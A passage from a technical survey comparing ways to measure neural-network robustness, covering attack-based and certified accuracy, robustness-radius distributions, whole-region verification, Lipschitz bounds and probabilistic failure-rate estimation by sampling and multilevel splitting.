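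A modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a record, but only 73.10% under attacks adapted to the modification, which is lower than the original network's score. Adapted attacks also reduce the score of another defence on RobustBench's list from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit such attacks because some defences only make adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them.

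Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) had warned about a related mistake in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Researchers often trained a network on adversarial examples from one attack, then used the same attack to show that it had become more robust. When Bastani and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, it appeared more robust than before when measured with the attack used in training, but not when measured with their own, more accurate search. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. It does depend on the verifier, but a sound verifier that is too weak can only underestimate the network's robustness.

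*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates how much ordinary accuracy networks lose by being made robust, which none of the figures above shows. It covers the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255, the newest of which date from 2024. Their average accuracy is 53.44% under attack and 87.49% without one, and the latter is 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel argues that papers should routinely report this gap, since a company choosing a network needs it to weigh the benefit of robustness against the lost accuracy.

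### Radius, frequency and severity

Robust accuracy at 8/255 treats an input that fails at a distance of 1/255 in the same way as one that fails at 7/255. The robustness radius tells them apart. Bastani and colleagues write it as ρ(N, x) and derive two statistics from it. Adversarial frequency is the probability that an input has a radius of at most ε:

φ(N, ε) = Pr[ρ(N, x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial severity is the average radius of the inputs that fail:

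μ(N, ε) = E[ρ(N, x) | ρ(N, x) ≤ ε]

Here x comes from the distribution of real inputs, which a test set approximates in practice. Despite the name, a smaller severity value is worse, because the nearest adversarial examples are closer. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, and use severity to distinguish between networks that fail about equally often.

Consider two networks tested on the same five inputs. In units of 1/255, network A has radii of 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9, and network B has radii of 3, 3, 3, 9 and 9.

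| ε (in 1/255) | Frequency, A | Frequency, B | Severity, A | Severity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 4 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The three rows compare the same two networks at different values of ε. At ε = 4, A fails less often than B, but at smaller distances. At ε = 2, A still fails on two of the five inputs and B fails on none, so the ranking by frequency is reversed. At ε = 10, both networks fail on all five inputs. Severity is then the average of all the radii, and A's is slightly better than B's, though it was worse at ε = 4.

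Both statistics require the radius of each input, which is difficult to compute exactly. Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each input where every ReLU keeps the same state, which reduces the search to a linear program. Any adversarial example this search finds is genuine, but a nearer one may exist outside the region. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the radius and may underestimate how often the network fails.

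CLEVER, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, tried to estimate a lower bound instead. If the leading label's score is 2 points ahead of the next one, and that lead can shrink by at most 20 points per unit of distance, then no input within a distance of 0.1 can have a different label. The steepest slope, here 20, is hard to find, so CLEVER measured the slope at a sample of points and used the statistics of extreme values to estimate the maximum. If the true maximum were 50, the guaranteed distance would be only 0.04, and the estimate of 0.1 might be too high.

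*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) cites a critique by Ian Goodfellow and reports that CLEVER's lower bound was often higher than a known upper bound. In such cases, an adversarial example already existed within the distance that CLEVER had estimated to be safe. CLEVER could handle large networks, but it gave a statistical estimate rather than a guarantee.

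### Reporting every radius

Binary search with a verifier finds the radius of one input at a time. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, do this for many inputs and report the whole distribution of radii. The robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of radii above it, though Bosman and colleagues leave out inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

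The search uses a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the search records 0.003. If the verifier cannot decide some values, the search still records the largest ε with a proof, so every recorded radius is a lower bound on the true one.

To save time, the search runs queries at two values of ε at once. Because the larger ball contains the smaller, a proof of robustness at the larger ε also holds at the smaller, and a counterexample at the smaller ε is also one at the larger. In either case, the search cancels the redundant query and divides up the remaining range again.

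Bosman and colleagues first applied this to 12 fully connected ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks are common in the verification literature, and none was adversarially trained. They tested 100 training images and 100 test images with BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, limiting each query to one hour. Unresolved queries left a gap around the radius in only 61 of the 2,301 combinations of network and image.

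For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, so most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. This evidence is limited, because a test on about 100 images misses small departures. When the researchers repeated the test with 400 images on some of the networks, it rejected the log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of values from a grid. The log-normal curve is probably best regarded as a good approximation.

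The ranking reversal from the example with networks A and B also occurs in practice. At ε = 0.012, a value that many earlier studies had used, a network named *net* was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and one named *relu_4_1024* on 93%. At 0.04 the figures were 49% and 66%, so testing only at 0.012 would have favored the network that is less robust at 0.04. Both gaps are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce with fewer than 100 images per network.

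The distributions also show that adversarial training increased the radii in *relu_4_1024* across the entire range of inputs, including those that were already robust. A weaker form of the training raised the average radius on test images from 0.073 to 0.223, and a stronger form raised it to 0.290. The weaker form also raised the network's accuracy on unaltered test images from 94% to 98%, but the stronger form reduced it to 78%.

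This takes a lot of computation, even for these small networks. Finding one radius took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time on average, and the 12 networks together took 8,132 hours, most of a year on a single processor core. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN on graphics processors and kept the limit of one hour per query. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the verifier could not settle any query for 30% of the test images. With the two forms of adversarial training, the share rose to 51% and 62%. The researchers left the CIFAR-10 networks out of further analysis because so many unsolved images made the distributions unreliable.

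### Who chooses ε?

The most common objection is that ε is arbitrary. Bastani and colleagues used 20/255 for CIFAR-10, while RobustBench uses 8/255, and no calculation shows that either is the right value. Bosman and colleagues themselves argue that choosing a single ε requires knowledge that the people selecting a network may not have.

One reply is that a comparison needs only a shared ε, just as crash tests use fixed speeds even though real collisions happen at all speeds. This works only when the ranking doesn't depend on ε, as it did at 0.012 and 0.04. In some applications, engineers can derive ε from a known quantity, such as the largest error of a sensor. Where they can't, the best reply is to publish the distribution.

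The distribution sometimes makes it unnecessary to choose ε. For example, the network *relu_4_1024* was more robust than another network, *nn*, at every ε. In other cases, the distribution shows how the choice of ε affects the comparison. *relu_4_1024* was more robust than a third network, *net_256x6*, at ε below 0.06 but less robust from 0.08 upwards, so anyone choosing between the two has to decide which distances matter. For networks too large for a complete verifier, attacks and incomplete proofs can still approximate the distribution by giving upper and lower bounds at several values of ε.

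### When the right label changes inside the ball

Another objection is that worst-case robustness assumes every image in the ball deserves the original label. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into one that people no longer see as a horse, a network that correctly changes its label is counted as failing, and a network that is robust throughout the ball must misclassify the altered picture.

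Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people classified images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people would score about 90%. They predict that networks' accuracy on attacked images will also level off at about 90%. They calculate that, even with unlimited training images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors.

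A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target. The measure is still useful, because people score about 90% and the best networks about 74%, and ambiguous images cannot explain that 16-point gap. However, more than 10% of balls may contain an ambiguous image, since AutoAttack searched for images that fool a network, and a search for images that confuse people might have found more.

The simplest remedy is a smaller ε, which leaves fewer labels in doubt. It works nearly as well for comparing networks that still differ at the smaller value, but it gives no guarantee about larger changes that are harmless to a human eye. Bartoldson and colleagues would rather change the attack so that it produces only images that still fit their label, and other researchers would vary the shape of the neighbourhood from input to input. The last two remedies keep the worst-case principle, but unlike a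 plain norm ball, they require some way to tell where the true label changes.

### Why these test points?

Certified accuracy describes only the balls around a finite set of collected inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that designers usually want to know about all the relevant balls, and proposes verifying the balls of similar inputs in groups to save time. A faster verifier can check more inputs, but its results still cover only the balls around those inputs.

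The defenders' main reply is that if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, the share that is robust in the sample estimates the share that is robust in use. For an accuracy of 73.71% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 images it would be almost 9 points, which matters for verifiers too slow to check more than a small sample.

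Bosman and colleagues' results give this reply some support. On the digit networks, they found no significant difference between the radii of training images and those of test images, even though the networks had not been trained on the test images. On five of the networks, they also found no significant difference between the radii of 100 training images and those of 400 others. A fairly small sample may therefore be enough to describe how a network behaves on inputs of the same kind.

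The sample has to be random because different networks have different weak spots. Across pairs of digit networks, the correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged only 0.39, where 1 would mean the images had the same order in both networks. For one pair, *net* and *relu_4_1024*, it was 0.13. A hand-picked set of images could therefore easily favour one network over another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness can also vary enormously between networks that differ only in the random seed used in training, so comparing training methods requires several networks from each method.

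The statistical reply depends on future inputs resembling the test set. An attacker who can choose the starting image as well as the change to it is not limited to typical photographs, and a camera in a new city may produce images unlike any in the sample. Even if future inputs do resemble the test set, a certified accuracy of 90% is only a proportion, so finding out whether the network is robust around a particular new input requires another proof.

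## The case for robustness over a whole input region

A deployed network mostly receives inputs that nobody has tested, and proofs take too long for a self-driving car to verify each camera image before acting on it. Researchers who favour whole-region guarantees would rather verify the network once, before deployment, for every input it could receive.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) argue that adding more test points cannot establish robustness over a whole input region, because covering a space with hundreds of dimensions takes far too many perturbation balls. With L∞ balls of radius 0.1, covering all 28-by-28 images would take 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

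### Definition 2 and its encoding

The condition that Katz and colleagues proposed for whole regions is Definition 2 in their 2017 paper. A network N is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in an input region D if and only if

∀x₁, x₂ ∈ D: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ ∀ℓ ∈ L: |C(N, x₁, ℓ) − C(N, x₂, ℓ)| < ε

For any two inputs at most δ apart, the network's confidence in each label must therefore be nearly the same. Definition 3 requires the same thing but fixes one of the two points. Here both can vary over D, so a single proof covers infinitely many balls, and engineers choose δ and ε once for all of D.

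The proof remains useful after deployment because it covers every input in D. As with Definition 3, a lead of at least 2ε guarantees the label, so checking a new input in D takes one run of the network and a subtraction.

To find such a proof, a solver needs a formula containing two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables. One copy receives x₁ and the other x₂. Under the L∞ norm, linear constraints keep each pair of corresponding coordinates within δ. The negated property is that some label's confidence differs by ε or more between the copies. Because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, the solver only has to check cases where the first copy has the higher confidence, with one query for each label.

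Doubling the number of ReLUs squares the worst-case number of combinations of their states. Ten ReLUs have up to 1,024 combinations, and twenty have up to about a million.

A wider region also makes verification harder. Suppose a neuron's sum is 2 at some image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 20. In an L∞ ball of radius 0.05 around that image, the sum can change by at most 1, so the neuron stays active and the solver never has to split on it. If D allows every pixel to vary from 0 to 1, the sum can vary by 20 and may well cross zero, which would make the neuron unstable in both copies. Katz and colleagues considered this loss of stable neurons the main reason global queries are harder. In 2017, Reluplex could handle global queries on networks of only a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local queries.

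They suggested dividing D among several machines. The parts have to overlap by δ, because otherwise no machine would check pairs that lie on opposite sides of a border.

### Why close pairs cannot always share a label

A stricter condition would require the same label for every close pair:

∀x₁, x₂ ∈ D: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x₁) = N(x₂)

If a classifier must give the same label to any two inputs within δ of each other, it must give every input in a connected region (one without gaps) the same label. Suppose an image labelled 1 is turned into an image labelled 7 in steps no larger than δ. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance between any two images is at most 1, so ten steps are enough for δ = 0.1. The label must change during at least one step, and the images before and after that step violate the condition. The same argument holds for a smaller δ, with more steps. In a network whose confidences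 vary continuously, the leading labels tie at the boundary between them, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close together.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) states this result for every classifier that has real-valued inputs and uses at least two labels. Its smallest example has one input and five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. A standard program fits a linear classifier that switches class at about 0.6946. Someone who checked only the training points would find the classifier robust at every radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch, but at the switch itself it is not robust at any radius.

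Every useful classifier has such points, so Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that tests at sampled inputs cannot establish robustness, and that any finding of robustness in the yearly verification competition must be wrong. This goes too far, because a proof about one image holds regardless of how the network behaves on other inputs, and the competition's local specifications require only such proofs. The critique still applies to anyone who proves robustness at 100 images and then calls the network robust without qualification.

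Failing the label-based condition isn't a defect either, since even a perfect collision-avoidance network would fail it.

The argument depends on the region being connected. If real images of 1s and 7s formed clusters more than δ apart, a network could change its label in the gap and satisfy the condition on every real image. A verifier would need a formal description of those clusters, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there generally isn't one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, instead estimate robustness by sampling from a program that generates meaningful inputs.

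Izza and Marques-Silva also ran label-based queries in Marabou, using two copies of each network. On three networks, Marabou found a counterexample within a minute every time, even at a radius of 0.001. On two convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, it found none in an hour. A counterexample was certain to exist, so the timeouts show how slow two-copy queries can be.

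### Limiting the change in confidence

Definition 2, like Definition 3, avoids the boundary problem by allowing the label to change near a boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva object that this misses the point of classification, though the 2ε test still rules out a change of label farther away.

Their objection matters less for networks that output quantities rather than labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should lead to similar control actions. An engineer would therefore want a limit on how much the output can change.

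The closer together two classes lie, the larger ε must be, and the fewer inputs the guarantee can cover. If a label's confidence rises from 0 at one image to 1 at another, and ten steps of size δ connect them, at least one step must change the confidence by 0.1 or more. Definition 2 can then hold only for ε above 0.1. If the two images are half as far apart, five steps connect them and ε must be above 0.2. The 2ε test would then work only for inputs where the leading label is more than 0.4 ahead.

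### Exempting low-confidence inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the requirement that the label must not change, but apply it only to inputs where the network is confident. They measure confidence by the lead, the amount by which the leading label's output exceeds the next highest. Let P(x) be the set of permitted alterations of an image x. For a label ℓ and a threshold t, the condition is

∀x, ∀x′ ∈ P(x): N(x) = ℓ and lead(x) ≥ t ⇒ N(x′) = ℓ

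Raising the threshold t exempts more inputs, so a network that satisfies the condition at one threshold also satisfies it at every higher one. The smallest t at which the network satisfies the condition is called the minimal globally robust bound. A variant of the condition rules out only particular mistakes, since a designer may accept a network that mistakes a dog for a cat but not one that mistakes a dog for a truck.

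Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for this bound by maximising the lead over all inputs whose label a permitted alteration can change. It encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each of these variables indicates whether a ReLU is active. Any vulnerable input the solver finds gives a lower bound on t, and a relaxation gives an upper bound, so the solver can stop at any time and report both.

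Two additions together made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast. The first uses relations between the copies. If an alteration adds the same brightness to every pixel, and a first-layer neuron's weights add up to a positive number, the neuron's sum can only rise. The neuron therefore cannot be active in the original copy and inactive in the brightened one, which removes one of four combinations. The second is an attack that starts from 10,000 inputs and adjusts both the inputs and their alterations to find confident inputs that still fail. The best of these raises the lower bound, and the neurons that have the same state in more than 95% of the successes are used as hints for where the solver should search.

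The table gives results for changes to every pixel, with the solver limited to three hours. The bounds are percentages of the largest lead that any input can reach, averaged over pairs of original and target labels. The last column gives the largest lead of any image in the data set on the same scale.

| Network | Neurons | Change per pixel | Bounds on t | Minutes | Largest lead in data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
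| Digits, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| Digits, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 | 30% |
| Digits, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 | 46% |

The largest network took five minutes, while one about a quarter of its size used the full three hours. For the largest network, Marabou could only place the threshold between 0 and 304% of the maximum lead, a range that includes every possible value. A search of around 70,000 images from the data set found vulnerable inputs with leads of up to 12%, less than half the true value of 25%. This supports the case against relying on test points, because the most confident failures were far from them.

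The last column is less encouraging. At a change of 0.1 per pixel, both digit networks have thresholds above the largest lead of any real digit, so for a typical label the guarantee covers no real digits. At 0.05, the guarantee for the largest network covers digits with leads between 25% and 42%. The condition applies to every possible image, including meaningless noise, and noise may set the threshold. The network could be robust on real digits with much smaller leads, but this method cannot prove it.

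In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call a condition of this kind asymmetric, because it applies even if the network is confident about only one of the two inputs. They found such conditions too strict even for networks that seem secure, and proposed a symmetric version in which the labels must agree only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose the network labels one input "walking" with a confidence of 0.95, and a close neighbour "sitting" with 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, the pair breaks the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. Allowing such a pair makes sense if the system passes its uncertain answers to a person.

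The two versions also require different amounts of uncertainty around a boundary. The asymmetric condition requires the network's confidence to be below the threshold for every input within δ of the boundary, on both sides. The symmetric condition only requires the confident regions of different labels to be more than δ apart, so the low-confidence strip can be half as wide. A network that never reaches the threshold satisfies both conditions without being robust anywhere. Any result therefore needs to include the share of real inputs above the threshold.

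### Abstaining near the boundary

The exemption can depend on distance instead of confidence. In a 2021 proposal by Leino and colleagues, which Izza and Marques-Silva discuss, the classifier gives a label only when it can guarantee that every input within δ would get the same one, and abstains otherwise. Two inputs at most δ apart can then never receive conflicting labels. Someone turning a 1 into a 7 in small steps would still cross the boundary between the two labels, but would pass through a strip of inputs where the network abstains.

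This builds robustness into the classifier, so every label it gives comes with a guarantee. However, it gives no label for real inputs in the strip, or for some outside it if its test for closeness to the boundary is too conservative. The test also has to be fast, because it runs on every input.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound provides a fast test. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for all pairs of inputs,

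|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

The smallest such K is the function's steepest slope. If K bounds how quickly the leading label's lead over any other label can shrink, dividing an input's lead by K gives a radius within which the label cannot change. CLEVER did the same division with an estimated slope, so its radius is not guaranteed. A bound proved for the whole region provides that guarantee and needs computing only once. If K also bounds the slope of each label's confidence, Definition 2 holds whenever Kδ is less than ε.

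The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. Under the L2 norm, the constant of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, since it never increases the difference between two numbers. The product is always a valid bound, but it is often far too high.

The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes the absolute value, shows one reason. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and adding the two outputs can increase the length by another factor of √2. The product of these factors is 2, but the slope of the absolute value is never steeper than 1. The product is too large because it includes the case where both neurons are active at once, which never happens.

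Layers can also stretch in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave positive values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such layers, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1, so the guaranteed radius is 1,024 times too small. Leino and colleagues therefore use the bound during training, which favours weights that keep it low. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certifiers of this type could be unsound, partly because they relied on an approximation that doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

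### Verifiers that track differences

Newer global verifiers get tighter results by tracking the difference between the two copies through the network. Suppose a neuron's sum can lie anywhere from −10 to 10 in each copy, but the two sums never differ by more than 0.1. Bounding each copy separately gives each ReLU output a range of 0 to 10, which allows a difference of 10. A verifier that tracks the difference can bound it at 0.1 after the ReLU as well.

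TwoSafe, the verifier by Athavale and colleagues, does this with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. TwoSafe uses one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference, and all three share their coefficients, which preserves the connection between the copies. It can handle networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and networks with up to 561 inputs. The earlier verifier for this kind of condition had reached 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe's test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable devices. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons in 2024, but it used a different definition of confidence and a different method, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

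Fukuda and colleagues add branch and bound in a verifier named SABRE. It splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's two copies, whereas earlier methods split on whether one copy is active. If the first copy's sum is higher by 0.1, its output is higher by between 0 and 0.1. When the sign is unknown, the relaxation also includes impossible cases in which the higher sum gives the lower output, and a split removes them. SABRE remains incomplete because fixing every sign doesn't determine the exact size of each difference. On 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it solved more than methods that split on individual neurons, and took less time.

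Shared benchmarks for such queries have been slow to appear. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original specification format could not describe several runs of the same network, which a two-copy query requires. The version released in 2026 can describe them.

### Whole-region proofs for control systems

Proofs over an entire input space are already practical for some small control systems. The competition's cersyve benchmark has 12 networks, each with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The inputs describe the state of a system, such as its position and speed, and the specification covers every state within fixed limits.

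The property concerns a safety certificate, a network that marks a set of states as safe. A verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the system's safety constraints, and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's dynamics into one network, so an ordinary verifier can take it as input. The time limits for all 12 queries total 0.3 hours, or about 90 seconds each.

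Such limits are realistic because there are few inputs, so a verifier can divide their ranges, as Marabou does for ACAS Xu. The region is also easier to justify than the space of all images, which is mostly noise, because most points within the limits describe a state the system could be in.

The queries also avoid the extra computation of comparing two independent inputs. The certificate has to evaluate both the current state and the next one, but the model calculates the next state from the current one, so at most six values vary freely. A proof of Definition 2 for a controller with six inputs would have twelve freely varying values.

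## The case for the probability of failure

A network fails a worst-case test if the perturbation ball contains even one counterexample, so the test does not distinguish one counterexample from a million. Researchers who prefer to measure the probability of failure argue that every useful network has counterexamples somewhere, and that engineers need to know how often they will occur.

*The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) makes this argument with self-driving cars. Any car that moves can crash, so people judge self-driving cars by how often they crash compared with human drivers. Heavy rain hides lane markings from both people and networks. If a manufacturer learns that every candidate network fails on some rainy image, it still can't choose between them, but it could if it knew their failure rates. The robustness radius doesn't give the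 failure rate either. Two networks can have their nearest counterexample at the same distance from an image, even though one fails on a tenth of the ball around that image and the other on a billionth.

Safety engineers already work with failure rates. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, give the example of jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it to show that the whole system is safe enough. For the most serious failures, aviation authorities accept a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set similar limits for AI. They point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

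The comparison suits engines better than software. DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, requires a development process that inspectors can trace from start to finish. The numerical limits come from a separate guideline for whole systems. But that process relies on people being able to read the code, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

### Robustness as a probability

Probabilistic robustness at a point x₀ requires a distribution R of perturbations as well as a radius. The failure probability at x₀ is

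p(x₀) = Pr[N(x₀ + r) ≠ N(x₀)], with r ~ R

If R is uniform over the ball, p(x₀) is the fraction of the ball's volume where the label changes. A locally robust network has p(x₀) = 0, but so can a network with isolated counterexamples, because single points have no volume. An engineer sets a limit, such as 10⁻⁶, and accepts the network if p(x₀) is below it.

Like Definition 1, this measure counts every change of label as a failure, even a correct change near a boundary. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, try to exclude such cases by ignoring any point that lies in the balls of two images with different labels. Their tool finds failures more easily by sampling only the surface of each ball, where they are more common, so its results don't give a failure rate for the whole ball.

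Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined probabilistic robustness over a whole input distribution D, because they considered local robustness too weak and global robustness too strong. For a network with outputs f(x), their condition is

Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖ given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − p, with x, x′ ~ D

Among pairs of inputs at most δ apart, the Lipschitz condition with constant k may fail with probability at most p. With k = 2 and p = 0.001, for example, the outputs may differ by more than twice the distance between the inputs in at most one in 1,000 of these pairs.

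Drawing random pairs is a poor way to check this, because two independent inputs are hardly ever close. For uniformly random 28-by-28 images, the chance of an L∞ distance of at most 0.1 is 0.19⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. Mangal and colleagues proposed computing regions that contain every violating pair and sampling inside them, but their paper has no experiments. A simpler approach is to draw one input from D and perturb it, which averages p(x₀) over D.

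### Counting every failure

The most direct way to find p(x₀) is to measure the failing part of the ball exactly. The earlier two-neuron network computes y = 1.5 − |x| for x between −1 and 1. Suppose y must be greater than 0.8. A verifier that tries x = 1 gets y = 0.5, which is a failure, and can stop. To find the failure rate, a solver must find both failing intervals, from −1 to −0.7 and from 0.7 to 1. Their total length is 0.6 out of 2, so the rate is 30%.

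Counting counterexamples is harder than finding one, partly because the solver can't stop at the first. It must keep splitting the input space until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

Each part is also harder to deal with. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the failing inputs form polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Linear programming can quickly determine whether a polytope contains any points, but computing its exact volume is #P-hard. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and a fast method for any #P-hard problem would solve them all quickly. Counting solutions can be #P-hard even when a computer can quickly determine whether one exists, as it can for logical formulas with only two variables in each clause.

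The same difficulty applies to neural networks, because counting the counterexamples in a ReLU network that encodes a SAT formula also counts the formula's solutions.

In practice, exact counting works only on very small networks. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) tested Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space in this way. It took between 4 minutes and about an hour on each of six synthetic networks. It had not finished after 24 hours on a seventh, or on any of the five ACAS Xu networks tested.

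### How many samples are enough?

Sampling requires only the ability to run the network. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n samples falls to about 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If n samples produce no failure, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, the test would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures.

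Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. At 1,000 images per second, the first test takes 50 minutes and the second takes 35 days. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, although larger networks take longer to run. A single failure among n samples raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

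Three million samples are also enough to bound the average failure rate over an input distribution, provided each sample uses a new image and a new perturbation. Bounding the rate separately for each of 10,000 images would take 30 billion samples.

No number of samples can show that a continuous ball contains no failures, so sampling can't distinguish a fully robust region from one with very few failures. Downing and Bultan consider this the main weakness of sampling. They suggest using it where failures are common and exact methods where they are rare.

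### Multilevel splitting

For very small probabilities, Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, a technique that goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. It treats one very unlikely event as a series of moderately unlikely ones. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the network fails when s(x) is at least 0. The method works as follows for a uniform distribution:

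1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level that the top 10% reach, say −4. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the ball or bring s below −4. This spreads the copies over the part of the ball where s is at least −4.
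5. Find the level that the top 10% of the copies now reach, and continue in this way until the level reaches 0.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the probabilities from all the rounds. If five rounds have a probability of 0.1 each, and 32% of the copies then have an s of at least 0, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.32, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

With 1,000 steps per copy, each round runs the network ten million times. For the example above, plain sampling would need only about 30 million runs to get within roughly 10% of the true rate, so splitting saves no computation. Splitting helps when failures are rarer. An event with a probability of 10⁻¹² takes only about 12 rounds, whereas plain sampling would need a trillion samples to expect one failure.

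Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that exact verifiers could prove or disprove. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172 false properties, typically in 3 seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion samples took 3 minutes per property and missed the eight with the rarest failures. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where it took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling.

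The researchers also followed a digit classifier through training meant to make it robust at a radius of 0.1. After about 20 rounds, failures at a radius of 0.3 started becoming more common. The training method's own verifier ran out of memory at that radius.

If a network has no counterexamples, the levels never reach 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. Even an estimate this small doesn't prove that the network has no counterexamples. The copies all descend from a few survivors and move in small steps, so they can miss an isolated pocket of failures. They also aren't independent, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

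### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, Levy and Katz's method, uses only about 1,000 samples per image. For each perturbed image, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. A wrong label counts as a failure only if its confidence is above a threshold, 60% in the experiments, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. RoMA makes up for the small number of samples by assuming that the recorded values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Their mean and standard deviation then determine how often the confidence would exceed the threshold, even if it never did in the samples. In one example the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the robustness score was 95.9%.

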